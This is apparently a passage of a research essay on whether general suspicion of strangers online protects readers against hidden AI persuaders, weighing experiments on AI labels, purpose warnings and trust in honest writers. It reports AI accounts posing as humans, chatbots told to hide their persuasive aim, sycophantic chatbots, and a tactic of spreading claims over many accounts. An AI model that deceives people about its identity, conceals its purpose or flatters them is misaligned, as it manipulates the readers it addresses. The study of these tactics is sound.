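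The Botometer logs don't clearly show how often users' suspicions were right. By Botometer's measure, most of the checked accounts behaved like people. Half scored below 0.35, and only 16.5% scored 0.8 or more. But people check accounts to find out whether they are bots, so a low score doesn't mean the user had accused anyone. Botometer is also weak at detecting the AI-written accounts that matter here, since Menczer says it couldn't tell the fox8 bots from humans. The logs end in mid-2023, before AI-written accounts had much time to spread.

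Suspicion was more accurate when many people shared it. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five different users had checked on the same day. Their median score was 0.63, and by August 2026 the platform had suspended 22% of them, compared with an estimated 13% of checked accounts generally. Many users also checked the same accounts for other reasons. Elon Musk's account was the most heavily checked on any single day, in the week his legal claims about Twitter's bots were in the news. A cluster of checks on Ukrainian and Russian political accounts came in October 2022, the month Musk blamed a "bot attack" for the result of his poll on a peace plan. Among the 801, accounts that spent the day arguing in replies had the lowest scores, which suggests to Elmas that combative opponents checked by many users are usually human.

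People who publicly call someone a bot may mean it as an insult rather than a guess about who wrote the post. Elmas cites a 2024 study by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, which found that Twitter users increasingly made the accusation to discredit and dehumanize people in political arguments. The study observed accusations as they occurred, so it can't show that readers would find the same post more botlike when an opponent wrote it. To test that, researchers would have to show identical posts to readers on both sides. But if political users do direct the accusation at opponents, honest people who write about contested subjects will face more suspicion than they would under a rule that treated everyone alike, and a persuader who agrees with his readers will face less.

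### Doubts that stop at good news

An experiment on a different kind of message supports the second half of that worry. In *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2025), pairs of people played a game in which a sender knew a rank and a receiver had to guess it. The sender couldn't lie but could be vague. If a sender who profits from a flattering guess says only "you're in the top ten", the receiver should conclude that she came tenth, because he would have mentioned anything better. The game measures how much of this skepticism people apply to vague messages.

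The rank was a meaningless number in some games and reflected the receiver's own performance on an intelligence test in others. Receivers always earned more for accurate guesses, so they had the same financial reason to be skeptical in both kinds of game.

When the skeptical reading meant accepting a poor rank, receivers were less skeptical than they were with meaningless numbers, and they were least skeptical when the implied rank was especially low. The researchers also reversed the game, so that senders profited from making receivers think badly of themselves and the skeptical reading became the pleasant one. Receivers then reasoned roughly as well as they did with meaningless numbers, which shows that they could reason skeptically about their own intelligence. They weren't any more skeptical than usual, though, possibly because they were already reasoning as well as they could. The results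 therefore show that receivers were too accepting of news they liked, but don't support the common idea that people are extra skeptical of news they dislike.

Hagenbach and Saucet studied messages that had to be true, from senders whose motives were known, whereas a forum post can be false and its author's motive is usually hidden. People may also care less about a battery plant than about their own intelligence. So the size of the effect won't be the same on a forum, but a similar tendency there would do more damage than a simple lack of suspicion.

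Suppose persuaders send half the messages about the plant, split evenly between the two sides. Each post should then multiply the odds of its claim by about 2.3, and one post from each side should leave a reader who started at 50% where she was. Now suppose she dislikes the plant's owner. She correctly discounts the post that says the neighbors are well, but takes the post that says they are ill at face value, which multiplies the odds of illness by 9. She ends up 79% sure that they are ill. She can truthfully say that she distrusts what strangers post, yet she is worse informed than if she had believed both posts completely, which would have left her at 50%.

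A persuader can't rely on this bias on r/changemyview, where people ask to hear the other side, but almost anywhere else he can choose readers who already want his claim to be true.

### Skeptics among the credulous

Readers also differ from one another, and a careful skeptic can be affected by what other people believe. Little's result on one-sided senders assumed a single rational reader, but the earlier *Propaganda and credulity* (Little, 2017) considers many citizens. They decide how strongly to support a government that exaggerates its achievements. Each wants to support it as much as it deserves, but also to do roughly what everyone else does. Some believe the exaggeration, and the rest know exactly how much of it is false.

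The model fits any decision in which people care about keeping in step. Suppose residents are deciding how many hours a month to spend campaigning against the battery plant. The facts justify 2 hours, but fabricated posts make the danger look as if it justified 9. A quarter of the residents believe the posts and spend 9 hours. The others see through them, but they give three times as much weight to matching the average resident as to matching the facts. If each informed resident spends x hours, the average is 9/4 + 3x/4, so

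x = 3/4 × (9/4 + 3x/4) + 1/4 × 2, which gives x = 5.

The informed residents spend 5 hours on a campaign that they know deserves 2. In general, if a fraction ε of people are credulous and everyone puts weight w on matching others, informed people move a share

wε / (1 − w(1 − ε))

of the way from the truth to the lie. Here that is 3/7. It falls to zero if people don't care what others do, and approaches 1 as they come to care about nothing else, however few the believers are. Skeptics can't pull the credulous toward the truth in the same way, because the credulous don't know that there is anything to correct.

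Little shows in an extension that much the same happens even if everyone recognizes the lie, as long as some people wrongly think that others believe it. This could matter in the market where the fox8 accounts worked, because a trader who recognizes their enthusiasm for a coin as fake may still buy it if she expects enough other people to be fooled.

Little's model also gives some reason to doubt that skepticism will deter persuaders. In the model, the government tends to produce more propaganda when the public responds to it less. The government holds back because a wilder claim might make half-convinced citizens doubt it, so when few citizens are half-convinced, it risks less by exaggerating. The model assumes a known government that everybody hears, so it weakens the argument that skepticism would deter persuaders on forums but does not refute it.

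How much this matters depends on the decision. Little expects the wish to conform to be strongest where people are punished for not conforming, as they often are under authoritarian rule. Someone deciding whether to keep her windows shut against the fumes doesn't need to care what her neighbors think, so her own skepticism protects her as well as the simpler models suggest.

### The distance from a uniform discount

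Readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiments did not discount messages until someone raised the possibility of AI, and then they did so only modestly. A reader who took the experiments' 19% figure as the share of persuaders would still sign the petition after one post, even on a forum where the true share, λ, was 0.5. The 19% is probably also too high as a measure of suspected persuaders, because it includes honest people who use chatbots.

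People's suspicion also varies with the subject, the tone and how welcome the message is. Telling readers to be more suspicious could therefore strengthen their doubts about people they argue with, without making them doubt friendly strangers who agree with them. To discount all messages equally, readers would need a deliberate habit that they kept up over hundreds of posts without prompting, whereas Zhu and Molnar's reminder came moments before a single judgment.

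## Whether distrusting the source weakens the message

In the λ model, a reader who doubts a source gives its messages less weight. In practice, she might distrust a stranger, read his argument anyway and end up closer to his view. Researchers have tested this by giving people identical AI-written messages, or conversations with the same chatbot, and varying the description of the source.

### Labels that readers believed

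In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an "expert AI model" had generated the text and others that a human policy expert had written it. They didn't tell the remaining readers who wrote it.

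Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the readers who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels made almost no difference to how much the text persuaded them. The AI-label and no-label groups differed by 0.11 points, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of less than 2 points, about a fifth of the total shift. Readers who thought the message came from a human expert moved about 1 point more than those who saw the AI label, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the text was, or how willing they were to share it.

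Both labels included the word "expert", so the AI label may have given readers a reason to trust the message as well as a reason to doubt it. The researchers also chose little-discussed policies on which people would be open to persuasion. Older readers, however, moved about 3 points less under the AI label than under the human expert label. Because everyone read a message, some of the 9.74 points may come from people trying to please the researchers, but that wouldn't affect the comparison between labels.

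In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found much the same with a live chatbot. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat.

But 98–99% of participants in every group, including the group that saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. Nearly a third of the unlabeled group falsely remembered seeing a label. Participants who did see one learned almost nothing new from it, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone learns that a supposed person is a machine. Gallegos and colleagues' result is better evidence on that point, because only 31% of their unlabeled readers thought an AI had written the text, while 39% thought a human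 had.

In another experiment, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of 955 participants held. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert", which gave the second group reason to think the chatbot was human. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, and the drops did not differ significantly between the two groups.

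The disguise only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people dropped out of the "expert" group, but the result also held when the researchers counted every dropout as unpersuaded. Still, people have more reason to trust an expert provided by researchers than an unknown account on a forum. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade equally well under two respectable descriptions, but it doesn't show that descriptions don't matter.

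Other evidence suggests that people's beliefs about the source sometimes do affect how much a message persuades them. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people perceiving them as AI. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, reports that the study's 554 participants gave up more of their belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought they were talking to a human. An AI that passes as a person may therefore be more persuasive than one recognized as AI, at least on health.

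### Warnings about the sender's purpose

Before the chat, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label on a card that also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. The card added that the chatbot had been told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. This group's support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups.

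People who had read the card looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label, so they hadn't just left early. About 79% correctly remembered the disclosure. For people whom the card had made aware of the chatbot's purpose, the researchers estimate a larger reduction of about 8.6 points.

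The researchers had presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the other groups had some reason to expect advocacy. Something more specific on the card must have made the difference. It could have been the stated goal, the description of the method or the order to conceal the goal, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

A much vaguer warning can also reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that argued against their views, or in a random direction if they were near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in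 their opinions by about 46%. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which side the chatbot would take, but this didn't produce a significantly larger reduction.

This is the best evidence for the defense so far, since the general warning didn't tell people that their own chatbot had a hidden aim. It also had no significant effect on their overall trust in generative AI. However, the work is an unrefereed preprint, and the size of the benefit is less certain than the percentage makes it seem. Across all the warnings, Orchinik and Rand found an average reduction of about 2 points, compared with an average shift of 8.4 points among unwarned participants. That is closer to a quarter than a half. The averages weight the experiments differently, so neither fraction is definitive.

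Even halving a message's effect may not protect someone who has to make a yes-or-no choice. Suppose the reader on the battery-plant forum takes a supporting post at face value and moves from 50% to 90% sure that the fumes are making people ill. If a warning halved that movement, she would still reach 70%, just enough for her to sign the petition, as the persuader wants. With λ at 0.5, the post should have left her at 63%, so she shouldn't sign. This is only an illustration, because opinion ratings aren't probabilities.

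Suspicion of a political motive has a similar effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* concerns chatbots that try to correct people's misconceptions. People who had reason to think the chatbot was biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to have it challenge their opinions again. But this suspicion made a correction less effective, so resisting persuasion doesn't always benefit the person who does it.

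In other cases, a warning changes what people think of a chatbot but not how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people describe a real quarrel to a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner saying the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and for a third group the banner added that such agreement could harm their relationships.

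Both warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them think it less objective. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologize or make amends, as people who saw no warning. A modest benefit remains possible, because the confidence intervals for how right people felt include effects slightly larger than the smallest one the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Even so, the main worry about this defense is that it makes readers more suspicious without protecting them better, which is what these results suggest.

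The results of these experiments may differ because the chatbots persuaded people in different ways. Someone who learns that a campaign chatbot argues for one side can look for the other side's arguments. The flattery warnings didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through those feelings. If so, a hidden persuader that agrees with a reader for weeks before raising its subject could be harder to resist than one that starts with an argument, even after the reader begins to doubt it.

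### Why an argument can survive distrust

A reader can partly check an argument about college athletes' pay by testing its reasoning and looking up its figures, so the argument may deserve some weight whoever sent it.

In their 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their labels had no effect partly because the messages were well supported. They had the model use evidence and expert endorsements, and they corrected its factual errors by hand. Boissin and colleagues also attribute persuasion to the facts in the conversation rather than the speaker's identity.

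If that explanation is right, labels should matter more when a message depends on its source, and research on other kinds of content fits this. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence because a camera was there, and the label removes that reason to believe it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubted headlines with this label even when they were true or written by a human. A headline makes a claim without giving reasons, so readers have little besides the source to judge it by. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

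By this reasoning, a personal story on a forum is more like a photograph than a policy argument. Once a reader learns that an AI wrote the story of abuse on r/changemyview, she knows that nobody lived it, and the story is no longer evidence. Gallegos and colleagues likewise expect labels to weaken AI messages more if the messages become more personal. Blanket skepticism might therefore work better against invented personal stories than against good arguments, but none of these experiments tested it on such stories.

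AI's advantage over human persuaders seems to come mainly from the amount of information it supplies. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its 4-point lead over debaters who had practiced against it disappeared.

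Participants rated the slower AI as more humanlike but were less persuaded by it, so seeming human can't explain the AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves were responsible, because the limits changed the length, speed and content of the AI's replies together. People may also have treated a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

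In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, which makes it harder to say that people were simply responding to good evidence. People whose partners made a larger share of false claims were also hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up.

In theory, a checkable claim deserves more weight than one that can't be checked, because a liar risks exposure. That risk is small if readers neither check the claim nor recognize that it is false. A made-up statistic about the battery plant then deserves no more weight than an uncheckable claim, though it looks like evidence. A skeptic might give factual claims full weight because their truth doesn't depend on who states them, but she is safe only if she checks them.

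### True facts that a persuader has chosen

Checking each fact isn't enough either, because a persuader can mislead without saying anything false. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot told people mainly what supported its side, yet an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of its 12,681 checkable claims accurate.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analyzed what a reader should conclude when a sender can't lie but can leave things out. Suppose an inspector has graded the air around the battery plant from 1 (dirtiest) to 5 (cleanest), with each grade equally likely. The owner can publish the certificate or withhold it.

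If neighbors took silence to mean an average grade of 3, an owner with a 4 or 5 would publish. Only owners with grades 1 to 3 would then stay silent. Their average is 2, so an owner with a 3 would publish too. The average grade among silent owners would then be 1.5, so an owner with a 2 would publish as well. Only an owner with the lowest grade has nothing to gain by publishing. Neighbors who follow this reasoning treat silence as proof of a 1, so the owner can't hide anything by keeping quiet.

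The argument works only if neighbors know that the owner has a certificate and which grades he would like them to believe. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that no inspector came, and that uninspected plants have an average grade of 3. Neighbors who hear nothing should then expect a grade of about 2.6. An owner with a 1 or a 2 gains by keeping quiet, because neighbors can't distinguish him from an owner with nothing to publish.

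On a forum, a reader knows even less about what an anonymous account is leaving out. Suppose a persuader posts 37 true facts suggesting that the fumes are making people ill, about as many claims as the unrestricted AI made in a conversation. There are 100 relevant facts, and each independently has a 60% chance of pointing toward illness if people are ill and a 40% chance if they aren't. The reader starts at even odds. How the 37 facts should change her belief depends on how she thinks the persuader chose them.

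| How the persuader chose the 37 facts | Effect on the odds that people are ill |
|---|---|
| He drew 37 facts at random and they all pointed toward illness | Multiplied by about 3.3 million |
| He searched all 100 and stopped once he had 37 that pointed toward illness | Multiplied by about 1.3 |
| He posted every fact among the 100 that pointed toward illness | Divided by about 38,000 |

If he stopped once he had 37 helpful facts, he could have found that many about 76% of the time even if nobody was ill, so they should raise her confidence that people are ill only from 50% to 57%. If he posted every helpful fact, the other 63 must point the opposite way, and she should conclude that people are almost certainly not ill. The 37 facts are true in all three cases.

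Real facts aren't independent or equally informative, and nobody knows how many there are. But the example shows that a reader can accept every fact in a post and still be right to distrust the overall impression, without deciding that the poster is lying. She needs to ask what someone with the same information would have mentioned if he had wanted to inform her, and then look for it.

This may be why warnings about purpose work better than labels that identify an AI. Knowing that someone instructed a machine to argue one side tells readers how it chose its facts, which they can't learn just from knowing that a machine wrote the message. Orchinik and Rand explicitly warned participants that a model might emphasize one side of an issue. The participants may have discounted the selection of facts without rejecting the facts themselves, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

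### From labeled chatbots to hidden accounts

In the experiments where warnings reduced persuasion, participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. A forum reader who doesn't suspect an account has no reason to apply such a warning to it. Suppose she recognizes 43% of AI-written posts, as participants did in the LinkedIn test, and the warning halves the persuasive effect of only those posts. It would then reduce the total effect of AI posts by only about a fifth.

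None of these researchers asked people to practice blanket skepticism, which is supposed to avoid this problem. They labeled particular messages or warned people about chatbots just before a conversation with one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that even their disclosure might have less effect as people get used to it.

The experiments could also understate how well a determined skeptic can resist persuasion, because participants had to read the message or stay in the conversation for a minimum number of turns. A forum reader can scroll past an anonymous account, although she then misses any useful facts in its posts.

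Hiding also limits the persuader. An account that answers every comment within a second in 300 words won't pass as a person for long. If it slows down and writes less, it may lose the advantage AI had over expert debaters. It can still be persuasive, since the slowed AI did about as well as the debaters who had practiced against it, and those debaters moved opinion by about 10 points. An operator could also divide 37 claims among ten accounts, so that each posts at a human pace and readers see what looks like ten informed strangers.

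Much of the effect fades with time, whether or not the reader was skeptical. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had discussed each issue only once or a few times. A persuader on a forum can keep posting, and nobody knows how much repeated posts would renew the effect.

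Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI. A bank with a customer-service chatbot will probably comply, but someone who runs forum accounts that pose as neighbors has a strong reason not to, because a label would reveal the deception. The rule therefore gives readers little help against the operators that blanket skepticism is meant to guard against, unless somebody catches them.

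If honest companies label their AI and hidden persuaders don't, the labels could even help the persuaders, because readers might take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the message. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier research on fact-checks, in which labeling some false news stories made people more likely to believe the false stories without labels. That research only suggests that AI labels might have the same effect.

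Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding the sender's purpose to the disclosure, similar to the EU's rules for political advertising, which require sponsors to identify themselves. Their experiment suggests that this would reduce persuasion far more than an AI label alone. They acknowledge that such a statement depends on what the operator chooses to report, and want it to be binding and open to audit. An auditor would still need to know that an account belonged to an operator before asking about its purpose.

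## Whether general suspicion lowers belief in true speech

A warning that makes hidden AI persuaders less convincing may also make readers doubt honest strangers. Opponents of blanket skepticism say it will, and argue that readers lose more from this than they gain. To test this claim, researchers have to measure belief in true statements as well as false ones.

### Judging better or believing less

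Suppose a reader believes 80% of the true claims she sees and 40% of the false ones. Researchers call the gap between these rates, here 40 points, her discernment. If a warning lowers her belief in false claims to 30% and doesn't change her belief in true ones, the gap widens to 50 points and she has become better at telling them apart. If a different warning lowers the rates to 75% and 35%, the gap is still 40 points, and she believes fewer false claims only because she believes less of everything. An experiment that measured only belief in false claims would count both warnings as successes.

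Whether a reader benefits from believing less depends on how much of what she reads is true. Suppose she sees 100 items, 95 true and 5 false, and a warning makes her 5 percentage points less likely to accept each one. On average, she loses 4.75 true beliefs (95 × 0.05) and avoids 0.25 false ones (5 × 0.05), a ratio of 19 to 1.

General suspicion does more good than harm when falsehoods are common or harmful enough. If believing a falsehood does as much harm as missing a truth, lowering belief in every item equally helps only when more than half of the items are false. The petition reader, who loses 7 points by acting on a false claim and gains 3 by acting on a true one, benefits from suspicion when more than 30% of the claims are false.

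One very harmful falsehood can also make the 5-point fall worthwhile. Suppose one of the five false items is a fake investment offer, and each of the other four does as much harm as a missed truth. The fall then prevents more harm than it causes if believing the offer would hurt the reader more than 91 times as much as missing a truth. A scam that takes someone's savings might well do that much harm. But a reader who worries about scams can be strict about investment offers and read everything else as before, so this is a weak reason to doubt every kind of message.

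A warning can improve a reader's discernment and still cause her to misjudge more items overall. If it lowers belief in false items by 10 points and in true ones by 2, discernment improves by 8 points. But if she reads 95 true items and 5 false ones, she loses 1.9 true beliefs and avoids only 0.5 false ones. Discernment gives the two rates equal weight, which would be appropriate if half of what people read were false.

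The share of false items differs from the persuader share λ, because persuaders can post true claims and honest people make mistakes. In the battery-plant model, 23% of the posts saying that the neighbors are ill are false when λ is 0.2, and 37% are false when λ is 0.5. A general fall in belief would therefore hurt the petition reader on the forum where λ is 0.2 and help her on the one where it is 0.5.

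### Warnings tested in three countries

Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, measured belief in true and false statements among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones from 1 to 4. A control group saw none of the six treatments.

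Three of the treatments imitated common practice: a fact-check that named whoever made a false claim, tips on spotting misinformation, and news coverage of the misinformation problem. The researchers designed the other three to do less damage to true beliefs: a fact-check that focused on the claim itself, tips on spotting biased news, and news coverage that added that misinformation is not widespread.

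The table below gives the American results in points on the four-point scale. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of items that would have to be false before the treatment did more good than harm, if a point of belief counts equally for true and false items.

| What American participants saw | Fall in belief in false statements | Fall in belief in true statements | Break-even share of false items |
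|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check naming who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 | 23% |
| Fact-check concentrating on the claim | 0.37 | Not significant | – |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | 0.14 | Not significant | – |
| Tips on spotting biased news | Not significant | 0.10 | – |
| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 | 47% |
| News coverage adding that it is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 | 33% |

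Only the two fact-checks improved Americans' discernment. If 5 items in 100 were false, even the fact-check that named the speaker would do net harm. It would lower belief in the 95 true items by about 10 points in total, and belief in the 5 false items by less than 2 points in total.

The results in Poland were worse. Both fact-checks reduced belief in false statements, by 0.21 and 0.29 points, but four of the six treatments also reduced belief in true ones, by 0.13 to 0.16 points. Polish participants who saw ordinary news coverage of misinformation were worse than the control group at telling true statements from false ones. In Hong Kong, no treatment had a significant effect, though the estimates were in the same direction. Hoes and colleagues suggest that the Hong Kong participants, who were younger, may already have known more about misinformation.

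The redesigned treatments were hardly better than the ones they were meant to replace. The differences between them were subtle, and more than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had noticed what they were shown. A more forceful redesign might work better.

These results partly support the critics of blanket skepticism. The losses were about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, every effect had disappeared. Few of the treatments had changed people's trust in journalists, scientists or other institutions. But someone who practices blanket skepticism would renew her doubts every day, and the experiments can't show what effect that has.

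Participants had little information to help them rate the political statements, and many forum readers are in the same position. But the treatments warned about misinformation rather than hidden AI accounts, and no participant had to decide whether to believe a stranger's story. A forum popular with persuaders may also contain far more than 5% falsehoods. If the share were 40%, most of the American treatments with a break-even figure would do more good than harm.

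Some interventions do make people more selective. Across 20 experiments with 26,863 participants, prompts that drew attention to accuracy improved the quality of the news people said they would share, mainly by making them 10% less willing to share false headlines. Sharing isn't the same as believing, but the result suggests that a prompt can reduce the spread of falsehoods without an equal loss of true reports.

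### Suspicion that falls on human writers

Hidden persuaders could harm honest speakers even if readers never doubted a true fact, because readers might doubt the people instead. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) found an early example among Airbnb hosts. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* reports that people had written all of the hosts' profiles, but participants trusted hosts less when a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, adds that this penalty, called the "replicant effect", appears where people believe that some texts come from AI and others don't, which is what a wary forum reader believes.

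Later work makes the size of the penalty uncertain. The LinkedIn paper cites a larger experiment by Li and Yang (2024), who put AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human writing and found that the labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the text was. Readers may be quicker to distrust a host they are considering staying with than to doubt a statement they are asked to assess.

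If the penalty exists, much of it will fall on honest people. In six further experiments by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), more than 4,600 participants tried to recognize AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. If readers do no better than guess on a forum where persuaders write a tenth of the posts, honest people will have written nine-tenths of the posts that readers suspect.

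In the LinkedIn experiment, nobody mentioned AI until each of the 214 participants had rated four posts, three of which AI had rewritten. They found the rewritten posts as trustworthy as the human ones, or more trustworthy when the researchers had told the AI to add an idea that the original author never had. This is consistent with the replicant effect, which requires readers to be thinking about AI. Zhu and Molnar found that readers seldom do so unprompted. The researchers had removed the authors' names, so the posts were anonymous to participants, but most were about marketing and news, and readers had little reason to expect deceit.

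Book reviews show how often suspicion arises without a researcher's prompting. Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and had a language model score how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. Only 4.4% clearly suggested it. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category, though the 35% represents just 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening had the second-highest rate, at 5.7%, partly because reviewers had noticed AI-made pictures and authors who didn't seem to exist.

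Some of these reviewers had specific evidence, and several people independently accused the same book. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Reviewers who mentioned AI complained more about thin content than other critical reviewers did, so a human author who writes blandly could be accused of using AI without having used it. Dibia didn't establish which reviewers were right. Some may have been good judges. He cites research in which people who used language models daily for writing recognized AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy.

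The low overall rate is somewhat reassuring for honest authors, but it doesn't measure how many readers had doubts. Dibia left out favorable reviews when he counted suspicions, and he deliberately collected extra one-star reviews. The book that drew the most accusations still had an average of 4.1 stars. Amazon reviewers have also paid for a whole book and read at least some of it, whereas a forum reader can dismiss a stranger after one sentence.

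People who admit to using AI may be trusted less than those who use it without saying so. Dibia cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. That gives an honest writer who needs help with her grammar a reason to hide that help, and the more people do so, the less readers can infer from a lack of disclosure.

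Messages on mental health forums come closest to the personal testimony that the Zurich accounts faked. For *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps volunteers write supportive replies to people in distress, and interviewed 15 people who tried it. The participants found replies easier to write, but expected that if such tools became common, members would begin to doubt replies that people had written entirely by themselves. The researchers call this "authorship spillover".

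Fifteen people predicted this, but nobody has measured whether it comes true. The support group for parents of premature babies that Friedman and Resnick describe makes the prediction somewhat more credible, because many parents stopped posting after a single impostor was discovered. Comforting messages are also especially vulnerable to this kind of doubt, because much of their value comes from somebody having taken the trouble to write. A reader who doubts that anybody did loses most of what the message offered, even if all its advice is sound.

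### Employers who stopped relying on letters

Hiring shows what people do when they have money at stake and know that good writing has become easy to produce. Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with written proposals. Employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so it helped them to see who had read the job description carefully.

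Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted its job. Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as lowering her bid by about $26. Among applications from late March 2024 onward, it was worth about $15. Between the same two periods, the value of a one standard deviation better reputation on the platform rose from about $28 to $46.

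Employers therefore kept hiring strangers and gave some weight to what they wrote, but relied more on records, much as supporters of selective trust recommend. Records were a poor substitute for proposals. The researchers estimate that everything else employers could see about a worker, including her reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had revealed, and able newcomers had no reputation at all.

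Galdin and Silbert simulated a market where employers could no longer learn anything from written proposals and AI changed nothing else. Employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs were hired 24% less often, the largest drop, because they couldn't make up for the loss by bidding low.

Employers hired less able people but paid about 5% less in wages, and on balance they came out ahead by under 1%. Workers as a group lost 4%. Forum readers would get no such compensation, because the testimony they read is already free. If they can no longer tell honest witnesses from impostors, they know less. They will also find it harder than employers to build up useful records of who is reliable. An employer soon discovers whether the code works and can leave a rating, but people who believe a political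 post may never learn whether it was true.

Knowing about AI can also make people value human writing more. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about. As a result, applicants didn't get more interviews. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters that people had written themselves more highly. Honest writers can therefore gain from general suspicion if readers can recognize their work as human, but they can't count on that on a forum, where detection is close to guesswork.

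### When AI makes honest people easier to recognize

Making writing easier with AI doesn't always make it harder to judge a stranger. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, models a person who reads a pitch and tries to work out how expert its author is. The quality of the pitch depends on the author's expertise and effort, on chance, and on how much AI improves that author's writing. The effect on the reader's judgment depends on whether experts or novices gain more from AI.

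In one of the paper's illustrations, expertise and chance vary equally across authors, and the boost from AI has twice the variance of either. Without AI, the quality of a pitch explains half of the variation in expertise. By the model's formulas, that share falls to a quarter if the boost is uncorrelated with expertise, and rises to two-thirds if experts get a much larger boost, with a correlation of about 0.7. The reader is better off with AI once the correlation exceeds about 0.44.

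The researchers then asked 343 people, half of whom had relevant experience, to write job applications or startup pitches with and without ChatGPT. 801 evaluators estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. ChatGPT made the pitches look better, but evaluators seem to have allowed for that. On average, they put the chance that a writer was an expert at 45%, whether or not the writer could use ChatGPT.

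AI therefore made the evaluators worse at telling the authors apart without lowering their overall opinion of them, so an experiment that measured only average trust would have missed the harm. The evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%, depending on the measure, though average squared error, the simplest measure, showed no clear change. They were also willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for better evidence, such as a background check. By contrast, Americans who saw news coverage of misinformation believed less but judged no better or worse.

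Authors from non-English-speaking countries were an exception. Among them, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and on one measure evaluators' errors fell by about as much as they rose for other authors. An immigrant who works at the battery plant might use a chatbot to explain clearly what she has seen. Readers who dismissed anything that sounded like AI would lose that gain.

Evaluators in these experiments were looking for expertise, which a novice with a chatbot can't completely fake, but a forum reader is often looking for honesty, and a persuader may know the subject well. AI will help honest witnesses more than impostors only where it helps them say things impostors can't match, such as checkable details.

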